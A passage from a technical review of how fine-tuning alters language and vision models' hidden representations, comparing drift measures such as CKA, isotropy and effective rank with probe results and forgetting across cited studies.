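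Simple boundaries could already separate the labels in the original 12-layer BERT, but fine-tuning pushed them further apart. The label groups moved in different directions and by different amounts, and they moved much further in the upper layers. Even there, the distances between groups had a correlation above 0.5 with the original distances on all four tasks that allowed the comparison. Zhou and Srikumar call this surprisingly high, but the preservation is fairly loose, since at a correlation of 0.5 the old distances would account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

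Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge that their method ignores how the examples are arranged inside each group. Another of their experiments shows that fine-tuning can change this arrangement and make distinctions within a group harder to recover. English prepositions have many functions. For example, "in" marks a place in "in Paris" and a time in "in May". A model that tags parts of speech has to put all prepositions in one group. After fine-tuning BERT on this tagging task, Zhou and Srikumar measured the distance from each of 40 preposition functions to the nearest other function. All 40 distances had shrunk, and a classifier trained on the new hidden states identified the function with 83.2% accuracy, down from 87.8%. When they fine-tuned BERT on the functions themselves, all 40 distances grew.

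So a model can keep its parts of speech in roughly the same arrangement while distinctions within one of them fade.

Rajaee and Pilehvar, who reported the massive change, fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to judge how alike two sentences are in meaning. They calculated isotropy for the unadjusted vectors, then after subtracting the overall average, and then after sorting the vectors into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average.

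| Isotropy | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors as they are | 0.000011 | 0.0041 | 0.0000025 | 0.00033 |
| Minus the overall average | 0.00011 | 0.0066 | 0.083 | 0.0061 |
| Minus each cluster's average | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

In the first row, isotropy rises more than a hundredfold in both models but remains very close to zero. In the second row, it rises for BERT and falls for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's apparent improvement therefore seems to come from a less extreme common offset in its vectors, like the shift in the four-word example, and not from a more even spread around their average. Inside the clusters, both models become less isotropic.

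The models' accuracy also shows that better performance doesn't depend on an even spread of vectors. Sentence similarity scores computed from pretrained BERT's vectors had a correlation of 0.54 with human scores, and subtracting each cluster's average raised it to 0.68. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.84, and the same subtraction lowered it to 0.80. The differences between clusters mostly interfered with this task before fine-tuning, but afterwards they contained information that was useful for it.

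Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude from this that the pretrained model's clusters had faded. Their plots also show that words of similar frequency sat close together before fine-tuning but not after. This is good but indirect evidence that the local structure changed in some way. It doesn't measure the share of neighbours that a typical word lost.

The two conclusions can both be true because a few large distances can dominate a measure of overall layout. Suppose eight words form two groups of four, one around (10, 0) and the other around (−10, 0). In each group, the words are at heights 3, 2, −2 and −3, so every word has one very close neighbour. If the second and fourth words in each group trade places, every word gets a new nearest neighbour and neighbour overlap is 0, but CKA is 0.996 and the average cosine is 0.94.

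The squared horizontal positions sum to 800 and the squared vertical positions sum to 52. CKA squares these sums, so the gap between the two groups determines nearly all of the result. If the groups were animals and vehicles, they would still be far apart after fine-tuning, but "horse" might be closer to "salmon" than to "donkey".

The studies also used different tasks, so their results may disagree partly because the tasks affect models differently. Fine-tuning a model to judge sentence similarity might change its local structure more than fine-tuning it for tagging does.

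### Generative models

Recent comparisons of generative models also show the largest changes near the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares the released base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average vector moved by less than one unit in most layers but by more than 12 in the last five. Hidden states in both versions also grow much larger near the output, so part of that jump may only reflect their scale.

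Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each input before computing CKA, so these scores describe whole texts and can hide changes to individual words. In the four-word example, a text that contained both "river" and "debt" would have the same average before and after the two words traded places.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved in a separate round of fine-tuning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the last layer's attention weights changed about twice as much as those of the early layers. The drift near the output therefore reflects larger weight changes there as well as small changes accumulated from earlier layers.

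Instruction tuning is broad, but Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied narrow tasks. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, they fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, question answering or translation. The largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA between the tokens' hidden states before and after fine-tuning was about 0.7 to 0.9. That is a bigger change than Zhao and colleagues found, but this study also used smaller models and compared tokens, so the narrowness of the tasks may not be the reason.

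Li, Sen and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed attention patterns far more in Llama-3.2-1B than in Llama-2-7B. The KL divergence between the attention weights before and after fine-tuning averaged roughly 7 to 10 in the smaller model and 0 to 1 in the larger one. They suggest that larger models already have more of the features a new task needs. But the smaller model was also trained for more passes over the data on most tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

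The content of the training text also matters. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) describes versions of Llama-3-8B trained further on text augmented with hypernyms (more general words, such as "animal" for "dog"). At the last layer, the models trained with hypernyms for all the chosen parts of speech differed most from the original by CKA, and those trained with hypernyms only for verbs differed least. Among the text sources, scientific papers caused the most change on average.

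A modern model's hidden states can also look both preserved and transformed in a single experiment. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on several narrow tasks, including the sentence-pair task that Merchant and colleagues had used with BERT. After 2,000 examples of that task, the average cosine similarity between a token's hidden states before and after fine-tuning was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22 of 26.

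Chopra then passed the same vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a programming construct or a phrase of refusal. The cosine similarity between the features before and after fine-tuning was only 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22.

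A cosine of 0.96 between a vector before and after fine-tuning can reflect a substantial change. The angle is about 16 degrees, and if the vector's length stays the same, the change is 28% as long as the vector itself. Cosines also tend to be high when all of a model's vectors share a large common component. For example, if a word's vector goes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine is 0.98, even though the component that distinguishes this word from others has reversed.

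But the feature scores may exaggerate the change. A feature counts as active only above a threshold, so a small change in the hidden state can switch it on or off. The autoencoder also learned its dictionary from the original model, and may describe the fine-tuned one less well. A random change of the same size might lower the feature score too, so a score of 0.557 doesn't mean the model has lost almost half of its concepts.

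Other researchers measure how many directions a model's vectors make use of. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) take the hidden state of the last token of each text at the last layer and calculate the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variance along the *i*-th principal axis. If the variance is equal in all *d* directions, the effective rank is *d*, and if it all lies in one direction, the effective rank is 1. In the four-word example, 80% of the variance is horizontal and 20% is vertical, which gives 1.65. Rotating, shifting or scrambling the words doesn't change this, so the effective rank can't show whether individual words have moved.

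Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, through three stages of training after pretraining. The effective rank of its representations rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and rose again when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program verified as correct. Supervised fine-tuning on a broad mix of instructions therefore doesn't necessarily compress a model's representations into fewer directions. This result doesn't establish whether fine-tuning on a narrow task would have the same effect, and the researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

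Another of their experiments affects how to interpret a high CKA score. They removed the ten directions with the most variance from the hidden states of pretrained models. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%. Even when they kept the top 50, it was only 30.8%.

CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, because it squares the variance. But this model could answer the questions without the top ten directions, and couldn't with only those ten. CKA can therefore be near 1 even if the directions that hold the answers have changed considerably.

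Rajaee and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT for sentence similarity, then removed the 700 of its 768 directions that had the least variance. The correlation with human scores fell only from 0.84 to 0.83, so the remaining 68 directions held nearly everything the model needed for this task. The other 700 could have changed a great deal with little effect on this score, and the score wouldn't show whether they still held anything useful for other tasks.

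## Whether the size of a geometric change predicts lost ability

A small change to a hidden state can alter the model's answer even when a much larger one does not. At the last layer, where the output head turns the hidden state into scores, one can calculate exactly which changes affect the answer.

### The margin identity

Take the model that should begin its letter to the landlord with "Dear" but might write "negative". Let *h* be the last hidden state, *u* the output head's vector for "Dear", and *v* its vector for "negative". The lead of "Dear" is the difference between the two scores:

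lead = *h* · *u* − *h* · *v* = *h* · (*u* − *v*)

Now suppose fine-tuning moves the hidden state from *h* to *h* + *e* and leaves the output head frozen. Then

new lead = (*h* + *e*) · (*u* − *v*) = lead + *e* · (*u* − *v*)

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, calls this the margin identity. The drift *e* changes the lead only through its component along *u* − *v*, because drift at right angles to *u* − *v* changes both scores by the same amount.

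For example, let *u* = (2, 1), *v* = (1, 1) and *h* = (0.5, 3), so that *u* − *v* = (1, 0).

| | Hidden state | Length of drift | Cosine with original | "Dear" | "negative" | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.5, 3) | – | – | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Large drift | (0.5, −3) | 6 | −0.95 | −2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Small drift | (−0.1, 3) | 0.6 | 0.98 | 2.8 | 2.9 | −0.1 |

The large drift almost reverses the hidden state, yet "Dear" keeps exactly the same lead. The small drift is a tenth as long, and it changes the answer. (A real vocabulary has many thousands of other tokens, so a drift as large as the first would probably put one of them ahead.)

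Dividing the lead by the length of *u* − *v* gives the distance from *h* to the nearest point where the two tokens tie, which is 0.5 here. The smallest such distance over all rival tokens is a safe radius, because no shorter drift can change the top token. Wu also shows that the loss can change by at most √2 × *s* × ‖*e*‖, where *s* is the largest factor by which the head can stretch a vector. A small enough drift is therefore harmless, but a large one may or may not do damage.

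The identity holds only if the head is frozen, and full fine-tuning usually trains the head too. The lead then also changes by (*h* + *e*) · (change in *u* − *v*), which no comparison of hidden states can detect. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained five models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights on Korean text and measured how much the loss rose on English and code. Freezing only the parts of the output head that received the weakest training signal, mostly in the vectors of tokens that are rare in Korean text, prevented 31% to 51% of that rise. When they fine-tuned models on English instructions, slowing the changes to such vectors prevented only 6% and 15% of the forgetting in two models with separate input and output matrices. Comparing hidden states should therefore reveal more about forgetting when the new data use much the same vocabulary as the old.

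### Random noise

A drift of length *r* in a random direction in *d*-dimensional space typically has a component of about *r*/√*d* along any particular direction, such as *u* − *v*. With 4,096 dimensions, that is *r*/64. If "Dear" is a distance of 1 from a tie with "negative", a random drift of length 10 typically changes that distance by about 0.16, while a drift of length 1 directly toward "negative" reduces it to zero.

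Random drift has no preferred direction, so its average effect depends mainly on its size and, as expected, measures of size predict the damage well. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, added random noise to 15 generative models with 0.14 to 7 billion weights and measured the drift and the loss of accuracy at classifying sentiment. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91 for CKA and nearly the same for two other geometric measures. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put all cases in the same order.) For 26 models that turn sentences into vectors, all three correlations were about 0.93.

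These figures would be high for almost any measure of change. Raju tested 51 increasing levels of noise, and both the drift and the damage grew with the noise. Any two quantities that grow with a third have a high rank correlation, as height and vocabulary do among children of different ages. Raju also compared 23 pairs of released models, most of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but measured only their drift, not their lost ability. The study is therefore very weak evidence about fine-tuning, though it is good evidence that geometric measures detect random damage.

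Even with random changes, some measures give too many false alarms. Procrustes distance, one of Raju's three measures, is the difference that remains after one set of vectors is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. It signalled drift in around 40% of the cases where accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, compared with about 7% for CKA.

### Real fine-tuning runs

The best evidence that CKA can predict forgetting after real training comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP to classify either satellite images or pet breeds, training the whole image encoder or using LoRA, with four learning rates and three random seeds. For each of the 48 runs, Xia computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models on a few hundred images from the new task. Xia measured retention as the share of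 its original accuracy that the model kept on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

The rank correlation between CKA and retention was 0.96. Xia then repeated the experiment with textures and traffic signs, which the analysis had not included, and found a correlation of 0.95. The table shows the learning rate that gave the best validation accuracy for each combination, averaged over the three seeds.

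| New task | Weights trained | CKA | Accuracy kept on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Whole encoder | 0.802 | 41.2 |
| Satellite images | LoRA | 0.900 | 86.4 |
| Pet breeds | Whole encoder | 0.676 | 21.8 |
| Pet breeds | LoRA | 0.935 | 97.7 |
| Textures | Whole encoder | 0.743 | 21.4 |
| Textures | LoRA | 0.945 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs | Whole encoder | 0.711 | 7.0 |
| Traffic signs | LoRA | 0.876 | 67.2 |

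Here too, a higher learning rate causes both more drift and more forgetting. On satellite images, training the whole encoder left 55.0% of the old accuracy at the lowest rate and 3.7% at the highest. But CKA provides information about forgetting that the learning rate alone doesn't. In the satellite rows of the table, the LoRA runs forgot far less than the whole-encoder runs despite using a rate ten times higher, and ranking the runs by CKA gives the correct order of forgetting.

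The prediction is weaker for runs that share a task and a method, where the average correlation was 0.79. It also covers only the order of the runs, not how much ability each one loses. The pet model had a lower CKA than the traffic-sign model but kept three times as much of its old accuracy. Every run trained an image classifier, so the study can't show whether the ranking would hold under a different training objective.

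### The same drift under different objectives

In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) varied the fine-tuning objective for E5, an encoder that turns texts into vectors for search. E5 had learned in pretraining to place matching texts close together. Tonmoy fine-tuned some copies on the same kind of matching and others on guessing masked words, and altered further copies at random. The table shows how far each change moved the vectors and how many points the model gained or lost on two search tests, MS MARCO and NFCorpus.

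| Change to the model | Neighbour overlap | CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random low-rank change | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Matching, LoRA | 0.597 | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Matching, all weights | 0.569 | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise | 0.570 | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked words, LoRA, Wikipedia text | 0.479 | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, LoRA, MS MARCO text | 0.434 | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

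The run in the last row used the same passages as the matching runs, so the choice of text can't account for the extra damage. On MS MARCO, guessing masked words did about five times as much damage as matching did with LoRA.

Tonmoy describes the amounts of drift as matched, but they match only roughly. The masked-word model in the last row lost 57% of its neighbours, and the matching model lost 40%. When the last five rows are ranked by neighbour overlap and by points lost, the rank correlation is 0.9 on both tests, about as high as in the studies that support geometry as a predictor. Five rows are too few to prove much, but they show how a measure can rank changes well and still predict the amount of damage poorly.

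Random noise and matching with all weights, in the middle of the table, make a closer comparison. They have almost the same neighbour overlap, and by CKA the noise moved the vectors slightly less. Yet the noise lowered scores by four times as many points as matching did on NFCorpus, and by about half as many on MS MARCO. No single number for the amount of drift could predict both results, though the noise figures come from a single run.

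The comparison also favours matching, since both tests measure search, the ability that those copies were practising. Practising search should harm it less than practising something else would. This supports Tonmoy's explanation that damage depends on how the new objective relates to the tested ability. But the experiment therefore compares a practised ability with an unpractised one, whereas forgetting after narrow fine-tuning usually concerns abilities that the training data never exercise.

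Tonmoy also tested BERT. Training it to guess masked words, as in its pretraining, left neighbour overlap at 0.836 and raised its NFCorpus score by 1.2 points. Training it to match texts reduced the overlap to 0.321 and raised the score by 16 points. BERT was almost useless for search beforehand, scoring 7%, so most of this drift reflected learning.

Some of the drift on unrelated inputs may also be harmless. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports that the hidden states of entities outside the training data drifted by about 11%, measured by cosine, under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and by about 5% under a method that limits forgetting. The researchers attribute this remaining drift to the model learning the format of the task, and found no link between it and forgetting.

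These results fit the margin identity, although a search engine has no output head. It ranks two documents by the difference between their vectors' dot products with the query vector, so here too only some movements change the order. Random noise spreads movement over many directions, while training concentrates it in those that reduce the loss on the new task. Movement in those directions may harm an old ability much more or much less than average. On NFCorpus, noise did more damage than training on matching and less than training on guessing masked words.

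The studies for and against geometric change as a predictor of lost ability therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Raju and Xia mostly varied how strongly they changed a model, while Tonmoy varied the objective of the change. Tonmoy also accepts that damage tends to increase with drift when the relation between the old and new objectives stays the same.

### How far the weights move

How far the weights move is easier to measure, because it requires no text, but it predicts lost ability less well. In Tonmoy's table, the random low-rank change was the same size in each layer as the LoRA change. The random change barely moved the vectors, whereas the LoRA change replaced 40% of their neighbours. Xia found that training only CLIP's last block could move the encoder's weights further than training the whole encoder did, yet keep 84% of the old accuracy, compared with 22% when the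 whole encoder was trained.

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the same problem in narrow fine-tuning, where models whose weights move equally far can lose very different amounts of general ability. The abstract gives no figures, so the paper is weak evidence by itself, but it offers a reason why drift and damage so often rise together. Under fixed training conditions, performance on the new task and general ability follow a single curve, and many methods meant to protect the model only change how fast it moves along that curve. Almost anything that grows during training would then correlate with the damage.

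*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared several possible predictors of forgetting across different training methods in a small image classifier. The size of the change in hidden activations explained just over half of the variation in forgetting, and the size of the change in weights explained between a third and three fifths, depending on the measure. The KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task explained 96%.

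### Large changes without lost accuracy

*Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the hidden states of an image classifier with 22 million weights could change while its outputs stayed the same. The researchers repeatedly moved the weights in directions that hardly affect the outputs, choosing those that lowered CKA most, and then corrected any change in the outputs. The network's hidden states ended up less similar to the original ones than an untrained network's were. Its weights had changed by only 1.3%, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test that the search had not used, had dropped by less than 1%.

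This proves that a very low CKA doesn't imply lost ability. It doesn't show that fine-tuning produces such changes, because the researchers searched for them deliberately and corrected the outputs at every step. They also found that matching outputs can conceal a difference. One small recurrent network, altered in the same way, still performed its memory task but was less robust when they disturbed its hidden states.

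In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) test a different claim, that a model's geometry before fine-tuning predicts how much it will forget. They pretrained 108 small language models with 4 to 75 million weights, varying settings such as the batch size, and calculated the effective rank of each model's output matrix. After they fine-tuned the models on Python code, loss on the kind of text they were pretrained on was similar regardless of effective rank. If anything, models with a higher rank forgot slightly more. This is good evidence against using effective rank to choose a base model, at least at this size. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't compare drift with forgetting.

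### Which inputs to measure

So far, drift has meant movement on whatever text or images the researchers chose. Wu compared two choices of input in a Qwen model with 125 billion weights, not counting a large built-in lookup table. The model learned to produce inflected words in seven languages, one after another, including Northern Sami and Amharic. Wu ran this sequence three times, training the lookup table in one run, a single LoRA module in another, and a new LoRA module for each language in the third. The output head stayed frozen, so every change in the scores came from the hidden states.

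General drift was how much the model's vectors for mathematics and programming problems had changed since pretraining. Old-task drift was how much its vectors for an earlier task's inputs had changed since it learned that task. Both are relative to the length of the original vectors, and the last column is an average over the six tasks that were followed by others.

| Weights trained | General drift | Old-task drift | Rise in loss on old tasks |
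|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 21% | 39% | 0.31 |
| One LoRA module | 68% | 38% | 0.30 |
| New LoRA module per task | 50% | 30% | 0.16 |

Training the lookup table caused the least general drift but as much forgetting as the worst method. The rank correlation between old-task drift and the rise in loss was 0.85 across the 18 combinations of task and method, and 0.71 in a separate experiment with Llama-3-8B. Such correlations are expected from the bound on the loss, which limits the damage on an input by the drift on that input. But each experiment used only one order of tasks, the Qwen results come from a single random seed, and the 18 combinations share tasks and methods, so they amount to fewer than 18 independent tests.

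Even drift on an ability's own inputs can be harmless or useful. With one LoRA module, the hidden states on mathematics problems moved by 97%, and the model's loss on the reference solutions went down. But the share of its own answers that were correct fell from 55% to 25%, largely because many more had no final answer that the grading program could read. With a new module for each task, the drift was 64% and accuracy rose to 73%. The inflection tasks may behave differently because Wu measured their drift starting just after the model had learned them. Its hidden states were then well suited to those tasks, so most movements would make its answers worse. The hidden states were never that well suited to the mathematics problems, which the pretrained model often got wrong.

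The margins also differed between programming and mathematics. Before training, the right token ranked first at the start of the answer on 60 of the 64 programming problems, and it still ranked first on all 60 under every method, despite drift of up to 39%. On the 128 mathematics problems, it ranked first on only 10 before training. After training a new LoRA module per task, it no longer ranked first on any of those 10, yet accuracy rose, so an answer can evidently begin with a different word and still be right.

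Xia's result probably differs from Wu's because different kinds of weights changed. Xia measured drift on the new task's images and could still predict losses on others. Training CLIP's encoder, fully or with LoRA, alters weights that every image passes through, so drift on one set of images is a fair guide to drift on another. Wu's lookup table holds separate entries for particular sequences of two or three tokens. Text that rarely uses the retrained entries drifts very little, while text from an earlier task that shares them can drift a lot. Wu's two LoRA methods alter shared weights, as Xia's did, and between those two, general drift ranks the forgetting correctly.

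## Whether lost abilities are still stored: probes and recovery experiments

Probes and recovery experiments can help determine what information a model's hidden states still contain. Measures of drift show only how far those states have moved.

### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether the film website's model still distinguishes nouns from verbs. We take sentences in which linguists have labelled every word, run them through the model, and record each word's hidden state *h* at one layer. We then train the probe to predict the label from *h*. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one list of weights *w*ₖ for each label *k*:

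probability of label *k* = exp(*w*ₖ · *h*) / Σ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h*), summed over all labels *j*

If the trained probe labels new sentences accurately, the hidden states contain something that separates nouns from verbs.

A high score doesn't prove that a model still stores an ability, because a probe can do well even when the model contributes little. "Walked" is almost always a verb, so a probe that can identify the word can guess its part of speech. A flexible enough probe can do decently even when trained on random noise. Merchant and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on two other sets of vectors: BERT's embeddings, which contain no context, and the hidden states of a BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, the embeddings scored 88.5 and the random network 83.9, compared with 97.5 for pretrained BERT. A fine-tuned model that scored 85 would have lost everything that BERT's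 layers add to the embeddings, even though the score might look good on its own.

### What BERT keeps

The table shows how far each score lies above or below that of pretrained BERT. All scores are F1, multiplied by 100.

| What the probe identifies | Pretrained BERT | Random weights | Embeddings only | After sentence pairs | After question answering | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
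| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −13.6 | −9.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Types of phrase | 84.4 | −12.9 | −24.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 95.5 | −18.2 | −15.6 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Types of named entity | 96.2 | −10.0 | −6.6 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | −15.0 | −13.6 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Phrases that refer to the same thing | 95.7 | −6.2 | −5.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
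| Properties of participants, such as intent | 84.6 | −12.2 | −6.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relations between two nouns | 79.5 | −40.5 | −20.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

No fine-tuned model lost as much as 3 points on any probing task, while the random network scored 6 to 41 points lower. Many of the smaller drops could be noise, since repeating the fine-tuning changed scores by up to 0.7 points. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not cause catastrophic forgetting of linguistic information.

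But the baselines also make the larger drops look more serious. After fine-tuning on question answering, the score for identifying who did what to whom fell by 2.9 points, but pretrained BERT had been only 13.6 points above the better baseline. The model therefore lost about a fifth of the advantage its layers had given it. By the same calculation, every other loss in the table is about a fifth or less.

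Another kind of probe tests for sentence structure. In "the dog chased a cat", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "chased", so "the" is two steps from "chased" in the sentence's tree. The probe learns a matrix *B* that makes ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² match the number of steps between words *i* and *j*. After the model was fine-tuned on sentence pairs or question answering, the probe still ranked the distances almost as well as before, with the clearest drop at the last layer. The share of tree links it got right fell more. A small change in two distances can reverse which is shorter, and the probe then picks the wrong link.

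### Other encoders lose more in their upper layers

BERT is unusually robust to fine-tuning. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks and trained linear probes at every layer. To check that the probes weren't just memorising words, they measured how much better the probes did on real labels than on arbitrary ones.

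In BERT, the probes for parts of speech and short phrases stayed at their original accuracy up to layer 9 on most tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall at layer 5, and in the upper layers it dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet. The lower layers lost less than 2%. Models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases kept information about parts of speech and short phrases in higher layers than models fine-tuned on sentiment.

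Durrani and colleagues then ranked each model's neurons (the individual numbers in its hidden states) by how much they helped a probe identify parts of speech. They trained one set of new probes on only the most useful 5% of neurons and another set on only the least useful 5%. The table shows the probes' accuracy before and after fine-tuning on sentiment.

| Model | Most useful 5%, before | Most useful 5%, after | Least useful 5%, before | Least useful 5%, after |
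|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| RoBERTa | 96.7 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 60.4 |
| XLNet | 96.5 | 95.0 | 91.2 | 35.2 |

Before fine-tuning, even the least useful neurons were enough to identify parts of speech with more than 90% accuracy, so the models evidently stored this information redundantly. Fine-tuning XLNet destroyed most of the redundant copies but left the best one nearly intact. Testing the top layer alone would show a severe loss, while testing the whole network would show almost none.

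The probes on RoBERTa and XLNet didn't reach their original accuracy at any layer, so nothing suggests that the lower layers gained information, although Durrani and colleagues describe it as moving there. A simpler reading is that the lower layers kept the information they already had while the copies in the higher layers faded.

Probe results also depend on which tokens' hidden states the probe uses within a layer. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had swapped places. They gave the probe either the hidden state of the marker token at the start of the sentence or the average hidden state across all tokens. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

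| Model | After grammar task, marker | After grammar task, average | After sentiment task, marker | After sentiment task, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

After fine-tuning on the grammar task, the probe's gains at the marker token seem to show that the models learned about word order. The much smaller gains in the average suggest that the other tokens already contained most of this information, and that fine-tuning mostly collected it in the marker, which the classifier reads. The losses after the sentiment task are harder to explain this way because they appear in both the marker and the average, though their size still depends on which is probed. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on sentiment and the probe had to detect swapped clauses, accuracy fell by 0.6 points at the marker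 and by 3.8 in the average. Mosbach and colleagues argue that a change in a probe's score doesn't necessarily mean a change in the model's linguistic knowledge.

### Badly trained probes

A poorly trained probe can also invent a change that never happened. Tonmoy trained two linear probes on exactly the same vectors from E5, the search encoder, to sort customers' questions to a bank by topic. One had 2,000 training examples and a fixed penalty on large weights. It scored 63.5%. The other had all 10,000 examples and a penalty chosen by testing several, and it scored 92.05%. The difference of 28.5 points comes entirely from the probes. (Tonmoy changed both settings at once, so we can't tell which mattered more.)

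Using the same weak probe before and after fine-tuning does not cancel its error. As Tonmoy fine-tuned E5 on matching texts, the weak probe's accuracy rose from 63.5% to about 78%, while the strong probe's stayed at about 93%. Judged by the weak probe alone, the model would have seemed to learn a good deal about banking questions. This may be because a penalty on large weights makes it hard to separate groups of vectors that lie close together, so the weak probe's accuracy rises if fine-tuning merely pushes the groups apart. If fine-tuning instead squeezed the groups together, the probe's accuracy would fall, which could be mistaken for forgetting.

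### Information the model doesn't use

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out that a linear probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information. The model may contain nothing that works like the probe. For example, earlier analyses had found that BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs often decide by shortcuts, such as how many words the two sentences share, yet Merchant and colleagues could still read syntax from their hidden states.

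Removing part of a model can test whether the model uses the information stored there. When Durrani and colleagues removed RoBERTa's lower six layers, its accuracy on sentence pairs fell from 86.4% to 61.6%, whereas removing the upper six lowered it only to 84.4%. We would expect this if the model relied on linguistic information in its lower layers. But the upper layers get all their input from the lower ones, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from missing linguistic information.

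A probe trained before fine-tuning gives a better clue than a new probe about whether the model still uses the information. If fine-tuning rotated every hidden state, a new probe could still find the information, but the old one would fail, as would any later part of the model that hadn't adjusted to the rotation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies this test to models fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model, and reports that the old probes still work. The margin identity suggests how this is possible, since it holds for a probe's labels as well as for the output head's tokens.

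In generative models, whether information still seems to be stored can also depend on the position probed in the text. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies information about a text's authorship before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Wherever this could be tested, probes trained on the original model generally kept working on the text's own tokens but worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer. New probes could still read the authorship there, though less accurately in four of the six model families on at least one collection of texts.

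The researchers then copied hidden states from one version of the model into the other. From the middle layers onward, copying the states at the positions after the text also transferred the change in answers. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the copied states affect the model's answers. A model can therefore get worse at answering questions about a text while its representation of the text stays nearly the same.

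### Recovery with a different prompt

Changing the prompt is the least invasive way to look for a lost ability because it leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose the film website's model answers "negative" when asked for a letter to the landlord about a boiler, but writes a good letter when the prompt ends with "Dear Sir". Those two words can't have taught the model to write the letter, so it must have kept the ability. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a different prompt restored abilities that a model seemed to have lost. Harmon and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added worked examples to their prompts.

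If worked examples restore an ability, that is weaker evidence that it was still stored than if a two-word greeting does, because a model can learn the task from examples in the prompt. To test for this, one can give the same prompt to a model that never had the ability. If that model does equally well, the examples are enough to explain the result.

### The invented biographies

Retraining can recover more than a prompt can, but the model may simply be learning the ability again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment in which such relearning is almost impossible.

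The researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city. One of them, Curtis Chase Emley, was born in Elk Grove on May 28, 1952, and works for HP. The researchers then trained a model from random weights in three stages.

1. It read short biographies of 100,000 of these people for 80,000 steps.
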